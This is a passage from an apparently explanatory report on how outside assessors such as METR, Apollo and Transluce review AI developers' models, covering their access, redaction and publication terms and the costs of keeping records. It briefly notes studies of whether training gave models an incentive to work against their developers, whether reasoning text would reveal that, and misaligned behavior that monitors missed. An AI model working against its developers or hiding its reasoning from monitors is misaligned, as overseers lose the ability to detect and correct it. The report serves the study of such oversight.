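| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
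| Access | Internal tools, similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, records of changes to training, and monitoring systems | A handful of models, with their reasoning text; selected tests; many old transcripts |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Two public reports | A public report, but nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redaction | Anthropic decides what falls into agreed categories of sensitive information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |

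METR's work at OpenAI comes closest to a re-review. OpenAI has asked it to look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. It will be able to test versions of the model saved at different points in the run and read transcripts and monitoring records, which would be impossible if OpenAI had kept only the final model.

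Apollo will examine, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers and whether their reasoning text would reveal it. Access to training records could help it find errors like OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning text. Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help the company's own researchers. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks this looks much like contract work.

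OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow assignments and cannot read the company's internal messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

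Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. These limits matter for old approvals because employees often remember a problem that nobody wrote down.

An assessor can report that an approval looks unsound, but the developer still decides whether to reopen it. Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to the board's safety committee, which will also receive Transluce's full findings. Publishing may be the assessor's strongest means of pressure under any of these agreements.

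### What outsiders can publish

METR's first long stay at Anthropic shows how much a developer can withhold even when it gives deep access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The work drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

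METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

Stronger publication rights don't guarantee fuller publication, because an assessor who sees more has more that could be redacted. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI,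 says that, apart from a few stated exceptions, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

When a committee of the UK Parliament asked about the redactions in the November report, Anthropic refused to supply the missing material. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter of 4 December that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. People outside the company therefore have to trust METR, which is still easier than trusting a developer's account of its own mistakes.

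Brundage and colleagues propose labels that show how much trust an audit requires. At the lowest of four levels, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator, while the public gets a shorter version. A regulator could then check whether a redaction had hidden a reason to reopen an approval.

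### The costs of keeping and sharing records

Storage is probably the smallest cost. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Storing an exact copy costs about $40 a month at roughly $20 per terabyte. Ten trillion tokens of training transcripts, at about four bytes each, would take up 40 terabytes and cost about $800 a month.

The benefit can be much larger. In the example of 1,000 items, good records saved 770 re-checks. At $5,000 each, that is $3.85 million, or $3,850 for every item submitted. If only one check in ten turns out to have such a flaw, spending up to $385 an item on records is still worthwhile. The staff time needed to keep the records accurate may cost more than storing them.

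Saved conversations can contain medical details or company secrets, so keeping them creates a privacy risk. A developer can delete the text and keep only its hash and the grader's decision, but then nobody can regrade the answer or look for faults the grader missed. Keeping a random sample of full conversations for a limited time is a reasonable compromise, though a small sample will miss rare faults.

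Giving outsiders access also creates more ways for information to leak. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them free use of publicly available models. In May, somebody probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. OpenAI reduces this risk by having its assessors work on site, on equipment it provides, but this also gives the company more control over what they can take away.

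Detailed records can also be used against the company that keeps them. A dataset manifest shows which copyrighted works a model trained on, and a note of an employee's doubts about a test could become evidence in a lawsuit after an accident. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because publishers suing it for copyright infringement wanted them as evidence. A cautious lawyer might advise a developer to write down less. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith auditing, as long as auditors follow established practices and the protection leaves no gap in liability. That would help the auditors more than the developer, whose records could still end up in court. A rule that treats missing records as a reason for an earlier re-check, like the US rule for chemicals, would at least give developers a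 reason to keep records.
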